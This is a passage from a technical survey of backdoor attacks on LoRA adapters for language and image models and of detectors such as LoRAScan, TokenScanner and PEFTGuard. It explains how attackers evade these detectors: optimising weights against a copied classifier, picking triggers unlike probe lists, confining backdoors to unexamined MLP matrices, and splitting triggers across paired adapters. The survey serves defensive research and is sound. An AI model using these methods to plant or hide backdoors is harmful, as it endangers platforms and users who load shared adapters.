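LoRAScan protects users by acting before the model answers. If a prompt contains the trigger and causes a spike, the payload never appears, without anyone having to know the trigger or whether the adapter is backdoored.

The same design makes rejections poor evidence that an adapter is backdoored. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, then at the reported rates LoRAScan would reject about 341 harmless prompts for every triggered one. A run without suspicious rejections doesn't show that the adapter is safe either, since the trigger may not have appeared yet.

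All 75 adapters in the test had backdoors, so the results don't show how LoRAScan behaves on a clean one. The spikes might not be specific to backdoors. Because A stays close to its random starting values, a large output from it may partly reflect an unusual representation in the base model, which a rare string could cause by itself. Running the same triggered prompts through clean adapters would test this. If the spikes appeared there too, LoRAScan would still block many triggers, but partly because it rejects unusual text.

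Rejected prompts can still help reveal a backdoor. A user could run each one in isolation, with and without the adapter, and compare the answers. If the adapter repeatedly turns a normal answer into a harmful one, and removing a particular phrase from the prompt restores the normal answer, the user has found a working trigger. That would be good evidence of a backdoor, but the user can get it only after someone has tried to use the backdoor.

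## Finding triggers in image models and their adapters

Most published detectors for image models check one prompt at a time, as LoRAScan does for language models. Far fewer tests let a platform or user find out whether an adapter is safe before anyone types the trigger. The two most relevant date from 2026. One compares pairs of phrases, and the other scans the model's whole vocabulary.

### How a word reaches the picture

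The two main parts of a text-to-image model, the text encoder and the denoising network (a U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.5), meet in the cross-attention layers described earlier. If c stands for the prompt's vectors and z for the unfinished image, then

Q = W_Q z, K = W_K c, V = W_V c

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of each query. The softmax produces weights that add up to 1, so every region of the image receives a weighted mix of the tokens' values. One token's weights over all regions form its attention map. In a clean model, the map for "dog" is strongest roughly where the dog appears.

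An adapter can place a trigger in the text encoder by moving the trigger's vector, so that the denoising network receives a description of something else. It can also place one in the denoising network by changing the keys and values computed from the vector, without changing the vector itself. Many adapters modify both parts, so a test that compares only text vectors could miss a backdoor.

### An ordinary adjective as the trigger

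*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MasqLoRA, an attack using adapters that draw cars normally but produce something else when the prompt says "cool car". With a cat, a dog and a plane as payloads, and 5,000 triggered images for each, the average success rate was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL. On ordinary prompts, the backdoored adapters' images matched their descriptions almost as well as a clean adapter's, scoring 31.4 compared with 32.4 on a standard measure of agreement between text and image.

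People often load several image adapters together. With four of these backdoored adapters stacked, attack success was still 91.6%, though the agreement score for ordinary prompts fell to 27.3. The attack was less reliable with adapters for artistic styles, where the trigger was "high-quality" and the payload was violent or otherwise prohibited imagery. Stacking four adapters lowered its success from 81.4% to 65.5%.

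An attacker who wants ordinary users to see an advertisement or propaganda can conveniently use common words as triggers. This makes the backdoor easier to discover, because people often type phrases like "cool car" and "high-quality" and would notice an unexpected image. A secret keyword avoids this problem. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of trigger and found that some of their backdoors still worked on all 100 test images after five successive merges with clean adapters. A user can therefore get a backdoor from a merged adapter whose maker didn't know it was there.

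### Comparing "car" with "cool car"

Lyu and colleagues also propose an audit. In the base model, "car" and "cool car" mean nearly the same thing, so their vectors should point in similar directions. A backdoor that turns a cool car into a cat has to pull them apart. For each pair of phrases, the auditor computes the cosine similarity in the base model and again with the adapter loaded, then takes the difference:

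drop = sim_base("car", "cool car") − sim_adapter("car", "cool car")

Suppose the two-dimensional vector for "car" is (1, 0) and the one for "cool car" is (0.96, 0.28), so their similarity is 0.96. A clean adapter might move "cool car" to (0.94, 0.34), which lowers the similarity by 0.02, while a backdoored one might move it to (0.28, 0.96), which lowers it by 0.68.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Lyu and colleagues found a sharp drop at the word "cool" in both the text encoder and the U-Net of a backdoored adapter, while a benign adapter stayed close to the base model. They appear to show only this one pair of adapters, and they give no threshold or error rate. The attack they tested, MasqLoRA, also favours the audit because it works by giving the trigger phrase the meaning of the payload. The result is promising, but it is little evidence of how often the audit would succeed on other adapters.

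A usable audit would first need a word list. Lyu and colleagues suggest common words that go with the adapter's main concept, because they expect attackers to prefer them. Such a list would include "cool", but it would leave out a secret key and the trigger in Rickrolling, an earlier attack that replaces a Latin letter with a lookalike such as the Cyrillic "о".

The threshold depends on the length of the list. Suppose a clean adapter has a one in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold on any given word. If the chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of crossing at least once over 1,000 words. To flag only 1% of clean adapters, the auditor would have to lower the chance per word to about one in 100,000. Checking the 1% rate would take several hundred clean adapters, since even with no false alarms in 300, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate would be about 1%.

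Those clean adapters should include some that deliberately give ordinary phrases new meanings. An honest uploader might use "cool car" to produce a particular customised car, which could also separate the two phrases. A large drop is therefore a reason to generate a few images with the phrase. The drop is harmless if they show the advertised car, but if they show a cat, the auditor has found both the trigger and the payload.

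### From attention maps to word pairs

Earlier work on image backdoors mostly tried to recognise triggered prompts while the model was running. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, noticed that a trigger can take over the attention maps of the other words. Normally each word has its own map, but with a trigger in the prompt the maps look alike. Their simpler test measures how far the maps lie from their average:

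F = (1/L) × the sum of ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖ over all tokens i

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map of token i, and M̄ is the average map. For example, with two tokens and an image with two regions, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each lie 0.71 from the average, so F is 0.71. The maps (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) give an F of only 0.07. The test flags prompts with a low F.

A second version compares the maps in more detail, using a classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. T2IShield reached an F1 score of 88.9% on two attacks. (F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of triggered prompts caught.) To locate the trigger, the method repeatedly cuts the prompt in half, generates an image from each half, and keeps the half that still produces the suspicious image, until only the trigger is left.

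This works when the trigger controls the whole image. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, a 2025 conference paper by Xu, Zhong and colleagues, showed that it fails when the trigger changes only one object. In an attack called EvilEdit, for example, "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, but the rest of the prompt still determines the scene, so the attention maps look normal. T2IShield's F1 score was 36% on this attack and 20% on another of the same kind.

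Xu and colleagues look for a mismatch in the object itself. Their method, GrainPS, pairs every word in the prompt with every object word and compares, for example, "beautiful cat" with "cat". It measures the similarity of their keys and values, averaged over the cross-attention layers. Some harmless pairs are far apart too, since a motorcycle store is quite unlike a store in general. GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, gives the same two phrases:

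score = sim_attention − sim_BERT

Suppose the attention similarity is 0.5 for both "motorcycle store" and a triggered "beautiful cat". If BERT gives 0.7 for the first phrase and 0.9 for the second, subtracting those values leaves scores of −0.2 and −0.4. Only the second score is below the threshold of −0.29, which Xu and colleagues set from 1,000 clean prompts. GrainPS then counts how many low scores each word causes, giving adjacent words extra weight, and flags the prompt if one word causes enough of them.

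GrainPS was tested on four attacks, with six backdoored models per attack and 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts per model. Its average F1 score was 91%, compared with 54% for T2IShield. It also identifies the trigger word.

The phrase audit is close to running GrainPS in advance, since both look for a modifier that changes an object's meaning too much. GrainPS needs BERT as an outside reference because the whole image model may be compromised. An adapter auditor has the clean base model, which seems a better reference because it shows what the same phrase meant before the adapter changed it.

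### Newer prompt detectors on backdoored adapters

Researchers have since tried other signals. *Efficient Input-Level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* introduced NaviT2I, which measures how much each token changes the network's activity in the early denoising steps. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks the attention maps from step to step instead of averaging them. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) introduced SET, which changes the strength of cross-attention and checks for an abnormal response. *BlackMirror* (2026) checks for mismatches between the prompt and the finished image, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

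One of the most recent methods avoids choosing a single symptom. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, describe each denoising step by a short list of numbers r_t, taken from the attention maps, the unfinished image and the predicted noise. They train a small network on clean prompts to predict the next step's numbers from the current ones. The error at step t is

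E_t = (1/d) ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where r̂ is the prediction and d is the length of the list. Their method, NDDL, averages the error over short windows and uses the largest average as the prompt's score. Short windows help because a backdoor may disturb only part of the process. If the error is 6 in five steps and 1 in the other 45, the overall average is 1.5, but the worst five-step window averages 6.

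The three sources of information work much better together. On one attack, detection accuracy was 59% to 64% with any one of them and 99% with all three. To locate the trigger, NDDL replaces each token with several nearly meaningless words and checks how much the score falls. With MasqLoRA, it recovered every token of the trigger, and no others, in 98.5% of triggered prompts.

Li and colleagues tested prompt detectors on MasqLoRA adapters that replace an object, as did *TokenScanner*. The table gives AUROC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones.

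| Detector | What it examines | Li and colleagues | *TokenScanner* |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | whether adding random phrases changes the image | 0.682 | – |
| T2IShield | similarity of the attention maps | 0.819 | – |
| Dynamic attention analysis (DAA-S version) | changes in the attention maps over time | – | 0.529 |
| SET | response to scaled cross-attention | – | 0.562 |
| NaviT2I | activity in the early steps | 0.918 | 0.806 |
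| STEDF | spatial and temporal features of denoising | 0.977 | – |
| NDDL | departures from normal denoising | 0.983 | – |
| TokenScanner's prompt version | the adapter's response to each token | – | 0.948 |

The results for NaviT2I show that the two columns are not directly comparable, and the clean prompts may be the reason. *TokenScanner*'s clean prompts included the adapter's activation word, which calls up its advertised style or character. This word produces a strong response of its own, so triggered prompts stand out less. TokenScanner's own prompt version caught only 69% of the triggered prompts for these adapters and wrongly flagged 5.2% of clean prompts. Over 15 attack settings, most without activation words, it caught 96%.

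Results for GrainPS vary even more. In one of *TokenScanner*'s experiments, with one prompt per adapter, GrainPS caught 94% of the MasqLoRA object backdoors. In another, with 500 triggered prompts and a threshold set on prompts containing the activation word, it caught 12%. Detection rates measured on prompts that don't use the adapter as intended may therefore be much too high.

All the detectors in the table check individual prompts. They can protect someone who is already using an adapter, but, as with LoRAScan, a run of clean prompts doesn't show that the adapter has no backdoor. Screening an adapter by trying each of the roughly 49,000 tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary would take almost a week at the 11.8 seconds per prompt that Xu and colleagues report, and it would still miss triggers that need two particular words.

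### Why a noise pattern is easier to search for

Trigger inversion avoids this by searching for the trigger directly. In diffusion models, it was first used on backdoors triggered by a pattern in the starting noise rather than a word. The best-known early methods are *Elijah* (2023) and TERD (Mo et al., 2024).

Image generation normally starts from noise with an average of zero, x ~ N(0, I). The attacker adds a fixed pattern δ to this noise, giving x ~ N(δ, I), and trains the model to turn the shifted noise into a chosen picture. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the model must account for a scaled copy of δ at each step to reach that picture, which leaves a matching shift in its noise predictions.

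A defender can search for a pattern with that property. *PureDiffusion* (2024) looks for the δ that minimises

E‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t δ‖²

Here ε_θ is the model's noise prediction at step t, after starting from noise that contains δ, and λ_t is the share of δ that should appear in the prediction. E is the average over random noise. Earlier inversion used only the first denoising step, while PureDiffusion uses many. *Elijah* then tests whether the model has a backdoor by measuring how smooth the outputs are and how much they resemble each other. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) runs a similar search with at most 100 rounds of adjustment.

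The search is feasible because the pattern consists of continuous numbers. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the starting noise for a standard image has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. The defender can compute how a tiny change in each number would affect the loss, and adjust them all at once. The defender can't do this with words, because there is no token 1% of the way from "cool" to "warm". It is possible to adjust a token's vector continuously instead, but the search may end at a vector that doesn't match any word.

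A trigger in the prompt also leaves the starting noise unchanged, as Wang and colleagues point out, so these methods have no shift to follow. As with language models that write free text, a defender who doesn't know the payload has no obvious quantity to optimise. Chen and colleagues conclude, as does *TokenScanner*, that *Elijah*, TERD and *Diff-Cleanse* don't apply to text triggers in adapters.

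Noise triggers are probably a minor threat for shared adapters, because someone who downloads an adapter normally generates their own random noise, and the attacker has no way to add a pattern to it. The user may, however, type a trigger word by chance or copy it from a suggested prompt.

Finding the trigger can also help remove the backdoor. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning left a backdoor largely intact, but fine-tuning with the trigger inserted in the right place quickly disabled it. This matters most for a complete model that is expensive to replace. Someone with a suspicious adapter can delete it, so a recovered trigger is mainly useful to them as proof that the adapter was backdoored.

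### Scanning an adapter's whole vocabulary

Nobody appears to have used gradient-based inversion of this kind to recover text triggers from image adapters. Words have one advantage over noise for this search, which is that they can all be listed. *TokenScanner*, the nearest approach, uses this by trying every token in the vocabulary and measuring how strongly the adapter responds. It runs the text encoder but never generates an image, so it takes only 0.4 seconds for an adapter that modifies the U-Net alone, and 3.4 seconds if the text encoder needs scanning too.

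The reasoning resembles the earlier argument about why poisoned examples might concentrate an update. If a trigger with vector h_t appears in many training examples, their contributions add up to roughly

ΔW ≈ G h_tᵀ

where G is the combined error signal. The response to another token with vector h is then G multiplied by h_t · h, which is large only if the two vectors are similar. With h_t = (1, 0) and G of length 5, the trigger gets a response of length 5, while an unrelated token at (0.2, 0.98) gets a response of length 1.

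TokenScanner puts each token into four simple templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. In the U-Net, the token's score is the median, over layers and templates, of

‖ΔW_K h‖ × ‖ΔW_V h‖

where ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the updates to the key and value matrices. In the text encoder, the score is the distance by which the adapter moves the token's vector. The highest-scoring tokens are the candidate triggers.

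To judge the whole adapter, the method divides the sum of the five highest U-Net scores by the sum of the 20 highest. This ratio is 0.25 if all 20 scores are equal, and 50/65 = 0.77 if the top five are 10 and the other 15 are 1. For the text encoder, the method uses the highest single score. It then ranks the suspect adapter against matching clean adapters, as described earlier. If the adapter modifies both the U-Net and the text encoder, the method uses the higher of the two percentiles.

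The experiment used 840 backdoored adapters, 120 from each of seven attack settings, and 840 popular clean adapters from public sites. TokenScanner had an AUROC of 0.960 and detected 96.55% of the backdoored adapters. Of the 29 it missed, 24 came from one attack, VillanDiffusion. A token from the real trigger was the top candidate in 89.4% of cases and among the top five in 99.4%. TokenScanner flagged all 120 MasqLoRA object adapters, with a trigger token ranked first in 74% of cases and among the top five in 99%.

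For VillanDiffusion, the overall score flagged only 80% of the adapters, but a trigger token was among the top five in 98% of cases. A screener could therefore generate images with the top five tokens for every adapter, whatever its score. This takes far less compute than trying the whole vocabulary, and it could reveal backdoors that the threshold misses. The tokens don't have to match the trigger exactly, because most fragments of a trigger and many neighbouring words also set off the payload.

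The test wrongly flagged 92 of the 840 clean adapters, a false positive rate of 10.95%. At that rate, if ten of 10,000 uploads contained a backdoor, the test would flag about 1,100 harmless ones. A stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate to 5.2% but lowered detection to 84.3%. These error rates may be acceptable for a first filter before image generation, but they are clearly too high to justify removing an adapter.

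Some false alarms are probably unavoidable. The theory applies to any word that recurs in the training captions, so a legitimate activation word should produce the same kind of response as a trigger. The clean reference adapters presumably have such words too, which would raise the threshold, so a backdoor can be detected only if its response is unusually strong or concentrated. The response doesn't show whether the word produces an advertised character or a hidden payload.

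As a control for six of the seven settings, *TokenScanner* trained 120 clean adapters with the same configuration but without the backdoor objective, and its method flagged none of them. The training configuration therefore doesn't explain the method's success. A stricter control would use the trigger word in captions just as often but pair it with ordinary pictures, as in the watercolour experiment proposed earlier. It is unclear from the description of the controls whether the clean adapters were trained this way.

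For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on the same kind of file, using 200 clean and 200 poisoned image adapters. At best, it reached 84% accuracy on payloads from its training set and 78% on new ones. It caught every poisoned adapter in both cases, so all the errors were false alarms. With 50 clean adapters in each test, the false positive rates were 32% and 44%. PEFTGuard did no better than guessing when trained on query updates alone, but training on key or value updates alone gave the best or nearly the best results. This makes sense if the trigger acts through cross-attention, where the prompt enters through the keys and values.

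The scan can miss some backdoors. On two newer image models, it worked well for three of four triggers, but "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top five no longer stood out from the top 20. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored full detection, but a screener wouldn't know in advance that this trigger needed a different setting. Scanning single tokens could also miss a backdoor that responds only to a combination of common words, if none of them has much effect alone.

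A platform that is worried about a specific payload could search for that payload instead of the trigger. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) uses the term "concept auditing" for testing whether a shared model has learned to generate a specific concept. This may help with a particular person's face or a protected character, but it can't find a payload that the platform didn't think to check for.

A trigger can also be a combination of adapters. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of image adapters that each behave normally alone and produce the payload only when a user loads both. A vocabulary scan of either file can't find the trigger, because no word activates the backdoor. Testing combinations would quickly take a lot of compute, since 10,000 adapters form about 50 million pairs.

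## Attackers who know the test

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from experiments in which the attacker did not try to avoid detection. An adaptive attacker knows which test the screener runs and shapes the adapter to pass it. Doing this against PEFTGuard takes no inside knowledge, because Sun and colleagues released its code together with PADBench. Anyone can train a copy and check an adapter against it before uploading.

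### Changing the weights to fool PEFTGuard

Sun and colleagues tried to get backdoored film-review adapters for Llama-2-7B past their own detector, PEFTGuard. They first added random noise to the trained weights. PEFTGuard flagged every noisy adapter, even when the noise was strong enough to cut accuracy on clean inputs from 97.1% to 64.6%.

Random noise is a weak attack, however, so a detector can withstand it and still be easy to fool. Suppose a detector adds up n entries, each multiplied by a weight of similar size. Random changes to the entries partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with √n, while the effect of coordinated changes grows with n. PEFTGuard's input for Llama-2-7B has 2³⁰ entries, so in a sum of that size, coordination could make changes of the same size about 32,768 times as effective. PEFTGuard isn't a simple sum, so this figure is only an illustration.

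The noise experiment also lacks a control, since Sun and colleagues report no results for clean adapters with the same noise added. If PEFTGuard flags those too, it has only learned to classify noisy weights as backdoored.

They then used optimisation to find changes that would make an adapter pass. They assumed a strong attacker, who has a copy of the detector trained on the same data with the same settings. The table gives some of the results, ordered by how many backdoored adapters passed.

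| Passed as clean | Clean accuracy | Attack success, all adapters | Attack success, adapters that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (unchanged) | 97.1% | 99.9% | – |
| 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% | at least 89% |
| 34% | 97.1% | 94.0% | at least 82% |
| 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% | at least 68% |
| 87% | 97.0% | 57.0% | at least 50% |
| 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

The last column follows from the others if both averages cover the same adapters. In the 65% row, PEFTGuard caught 35% of the adapters. Even if those had 100% attack success, the adapters that passed must have averaged at least (79.1 − 35)/65 = 68% for the overall average to be 79.1%. These figures are approximate because the share that passed varied by up to 13 percentage points between runs.

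### Is that a considerable cost?

Sun and colleagues conclude that such changes significantly degrade the model, which is a considerable drawback for the attacker. Only some of their clean accuracy results support this conclusion. In eight of the 13 combinations of method and strength they tried, clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its original value, a difference an ordinary user would not notice.

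The attacker loses some reliability, but a backdoor that works 79% of the time is still a serious problem. Even 45.5% is about ten times the 4.6% that Sun and colleagues give elsewhere for film reviews without an attack. PADBench counts even a group with an average attack success of 11.2% as backdoored, so by that standard every row in the table describes a dangerous adapter.

The averages also hide large differences between adapters. When all of them passed, attack success had a mean of 45.5% and a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is just under 50 points, reached only if every adapter is at either 0 or 100%. If the reported standard deviation refers to differences between adapters, slightly under half of them kept an almost intact backdoor and the others lost theirs. An attacker can measure an adapter's attack success before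 uploading it, so the average understates the threat.

Low pass rates aren't very reassuring either. If each backdoored adapter has a 16% chance of passing and the chances are independent, a platform that receives ten of them has an 83% chance of letting at least one through. At a 16% pass rate, the attacker has given up less than two percentage points of attack success.

The word "considerable" therefore fits only the strongest changes. The experiment may overstate the danger to a platform that trains its detector on a private collection of adapters, because the attacker's copy of the detector would be less accurate. It may also understate the danger, because Sun and colleagues tested only one adaptive strategy, modifying finished adapters.

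### An attack that PEFTGuard missed completely

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* reports that PEFTGuard classified every adapter as clean, including all those with a new kind of backdoor. This happened for each of the four public adapters that the researchers targeted. According to the paper, the attack leaves no backdoor signal in the weights that a test can isolate.

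PEFTGuard would have produced the same figures by labeling every adapter clean. That is a realistic possibility, because classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained on one attack often had 50% accuracy on another, apparently because they labeled every adapter clean. The four targets' tasks are judging the safety of answers, chatting, masking personal information and giving medical advice, most of which are absent from PADBench. The paper doesn't state which adapters it used to train PEFTGuard.

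Results for another detector make the second reading more plausible. LLMScan, a behavioural test that examines the model's internal computation, detected between 22% and 89% of the backdoored adapters, depending on the target. PEFTGuard's detection rate was exactly zero for all four targets, although one would expect an attack's success against it to vary between targets too. This isn't conclusive, since an attack could in principle defeat one detector completely and another only in part.

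One could decide between the readings by running the same PEFTGuard classifier on ordinary backdoored adapters with the same base model, task, rank and adapted matrices. If it caught those but missed the new ones, the attack would have evaded it, whereas missing both would mean the classifier doesn't work on these targets. The paper includes this control for LLMScan. Averaged over the four targets, LLMScan's AUROC was 0.81 on two ordinary kinds of backdoored adapter and 0.69 on the new kind. The new attack did make detection harder, but LLMScan was already far from reliable on the ordinary adapters.

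PEFTGuard's raw scores would also help. If the backdoored adapters scored higher than the clean ones but below the threshold, lowering the threshold would restore some detection. One could also retrain PEFTGuard on examples of the new attack. If it then detected other adapters backdoored the same way, that would show that the weights contain a trace the original classifier had not learned to recognise.

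The researchers designed this attack mainly to preserve the adapter's normal performance and keep the backdoor from activating by accident. They ran the detectors afterwards, so it wasn't strictly an adaptive attack on PEFTGuard. The backdoors worked on 67% to 82% of triggered inputs, and task performance stayed close to that of the original adapters. But the payload also appeared on 7% to 35% of inputs that lacked the full trigger, so a behavioural test might find these backdoors more easily than ones that activate only on the full trigger.

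### Detectors without an adaptive test

Neither of the two main spectral detectors has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to their twenty-number test, and they call robustness to adaptive attackers an open problem. They expect that making the update less conspicuous would weaken the backdoor, but they didn't measure this. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test Z-PEFT against an attacker who imitates the spectra of clean adapters, which they list as a limitation.

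It is hard to predict how either test would do. An attacker has few values to match when a test uses only twenty numbers, and very different updates can share the same singular values. A test based on a billion numbers is harder to match exactly, but small coordinated changes across many entries can shift its score, as they did with PEFTGuard. Z-PEFT falls between these cases, with 49,152 numbers. An ordinary change of training method can be enough to make it fail, since it ranked AdaLoRA adapters in reverse.

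Work on image classifiers suggests that to evade defences that work on the weights, attackers have to design backdoors specifically to hide there. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors designed to hide in a model's inputs or internal activity were usually still vulnerable to these defences. A backdoor designed to hide in the weights as well resisted the defences they tested.

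Behavioural tests with a fixed list of probes are vulnerable because, as Lelle notes, an attacker who knows the common lists could choose a trigger unlike anything on them. The "system override" trigger defeated the gap statistic in this way, although Lelle chose it to study generalisation and not to evade the test. With the threshold from the earlier trigger, the mean attack rate clearly flagged two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was borderline.

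With 25 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 79% for the new trigger, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger, while clean accuracy was about the same. Adding more poisoned examples might close the gap, but Lelle didn't test this. A screener can make the attacker's choice of trigger harder by keeping the list private and changing it often, but no list covers every possible phrase.

If the defender ran a weight-based test alongside the probes, an attacker would have to pass both. On Lelle's 34 small Qwen adapters, the two tests together missed no backdoor, although their scores had a rank correlation of 0.74, so they partly measured the same thing. None of those adapters was designed to pass either test. The weight test also failed on the 7B model, so the defender would have only the probes there.

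### Backdoors in matrices that a test doesn't read

An attacker may not need to disguise a backdoor if it is in a part of the file that the detector doesn't examine. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT examine the query and value updates in every layer, and the twenty-number detector examines all four attention updates in a single layer, so none of them examines the MLP.

An adapter like Lelle's contains 196 updates, seven in each of 28 layers. PEFTGuard's usual input would cover 56 of them, or 29%, and the twenty-number detector would cover four, or 2%. If two adapters have identical updates in the places a detector covers, it gives them identical scores, even if their other updates differ. More training data or a better threshold can't help it tell them apart.

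Experiments by Lelle and by Liu and colleagues suggest that the MLP is a plausible place for a backdoor, but they don't show that an attention-only test would have missed the adapters. Ordinary training adjusts all the adapted matrices together, so a backdoor that works mainly through the MLP can still leave traces in the others. In the small Qwen model, the average size of the attention updates alone ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones with an AUROC of 0.900. Leaving matrices out of the test is therefore most serious when an attacker deliberately confines the backdoor to them. Lelle lists experiments on adapters restricted to attention or to the MLP as future work.

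A screener can easily notice some of this by listing the matrices that a file modifies, and a test should return "not covered" rather than "clean" when it covers only some of them. Extending the tests to the whole file is harder. For Llama-2-7B, the attention and MLP updates together contain about 6.5 billion numbers, six times PEFTGuard's current input, and the MLP matrices have a different shape from the attention matrices. Spectral statistics are easier to extend because one can compute them for a matrix of any shape. Either kind of detector would also need labelled adapters that modify the MLP, which PADBench doesn't provide.

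### What theory rules out

Even a test that covers every matrix can't be guaranteed to find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that certain backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test, under some standard assumptions in cryptography and computational complexity.

Their definition compares two ways of producing a model, an honest one and a malicious one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, the difference

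|Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags an honest model]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the size parameter n grows. The two probabilities are the true and false positive rates. A test that flags 5% of honest models would thus flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. This holds at every threshold, so the AUROC of any efficient test is practically 0.5.

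The strength of the result depends on what the tester may examine. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add such a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which let software verify who issued a file. An efficient tester can't find an input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. Each triggered input carries its own signature, so someone who has seen several still can't make another. That would defeat a list of probes, a trigger search and any attempt to reuse a captured trigger.

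But the modified classifier has to contain a part that checks signatures, and the black-box version of the theorem doesn't guarantee that this part is hidden from someone who reads the weights. A screener of adapters always has the weights, so this version doesn't cover the screener's case. It also doesn't show that a low-rank update to a frozen language model could carry out the check.

In the white-box version, the tester has the complete model, and the guarantee covers far fewer kinds of model. The main proof concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random weights and trains only a simple classifier on top. A second construction covers a network with one hidden layer of random weights. In both cases the attacker tampers with the supposedly random numbers, and no efficient test can distinguish the result from numbers that were really drawn at random.

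Goldwasser and colleagues give no comparable proof for adapter weights, which come mostly from training. Training on poisoned data evidently leaves traces in many cases, since PEFTGuard identifies familiar attacks with 98% to 100% accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a carefully constructed backdoor can be undetectable in certain models.

Adapters may still be vulnerable to such constructions. The matrix A starts out random and changes little in training, so it loosely resembles the models in the proof, but this doesn't prove that the result extends to adapters. A real screener also has less information than the theorem's tester, who knows exactly how honest models are produced. Nobody knows the full range of data and settings behind honest uploads. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee, but experiments are needed to determine how well a particular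 test works on trained adapters.

### What a fair evaluation would contain

A fair experiment would fix the detector and its threshold before the attack begins, using clean adapters from many tasks and training recipes. It would also report the false positive rate at that threshold, because otherwise a detector that flags almost everything can appear robust.

It would then test attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One might know only that the platform screens adapters, another might have the published description of the test, and a third might have an exact copy. Sun and colleagues assumed something close to the third for their optimised attacks. A platform with a private training set would probably face the second, and the difference between the results for the second and third attackers would show how much secrecy helps.

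The attacker should be free to choose the trigger, the payload, the adapted matrices and the training method, and the experiment should cover several base models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another, and that their effectiveness depended on the model's architecture and prior safety training. Detecting one attack on one model is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

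The main result should be the share of adapters that pass the test, keep a working backdoor and still do their advertised job. Separate rates for each don't determine this share. If 65 of 100 adapters pass and 79 have a working backdoor, anywhere from 44 to 65 could do both. The researchers would have to define "working" in advance, for example as an attack success rate of at least 50%, and count the attacker's attempts. They would also need to test enough adapters, because even if none of 100 passes, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

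Two control groups would make the result much easier to interpret. Ordinary backdoored adapters made with the same base models and tasks would show whether the detector works in this setting. Clean adapters with the same kind of changes to their weights would show whether the detector reacts to those changes or to the backdoor.

Finally, after the first round, the researchers should retrain the detector on some of the adapters that passed, let the attacker respond, and report detection and attack success again. A harmless payload, such as a fixed word, is enough for these experiments, and the researchers can publish the pass rates without releasing the adapters.

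## What platforms and users can run

None of the detectors described so far has gone through such an evaluation. A test that doesn't stop a determined attacker can still be useful if people can run it. Hosting platforms already scan every upload and could add a test there, but the scans they document look for malicious code, which a learned backdoor doesn't contain.

### What Hugging Face and Civitai scan for

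According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform checks every file in a repository each time someone commits a change. Much of this checking focuses on pickle, an older format for Python data and the default for weights saved with PyTorch. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored data. Those instructions can import and run a function, so opening a file of weights can install malware. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless file that prints a taunt when someone loads it, then returns the expected data.

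Hugging Face extracts the list of imports from each pickle file without running it, displays the list next to the file, and highlights suspicious entries. It also runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Hugging Face warns that the import check isn't foolproof and that users remain responsible for what they load. A missing badge doesn't mean a file has passed, since the file may still be waiting for its scan.

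Several outside companies also scan models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's Guardian catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on that company. The *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, another security company, describes a tool that analyses any code inside a model file to check whether it is malicious, because such code is often harmless. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service. VirusTotal (2025) mentions hidden backdoors among the risks of shared models, but the tools it describes examine code and file formats.

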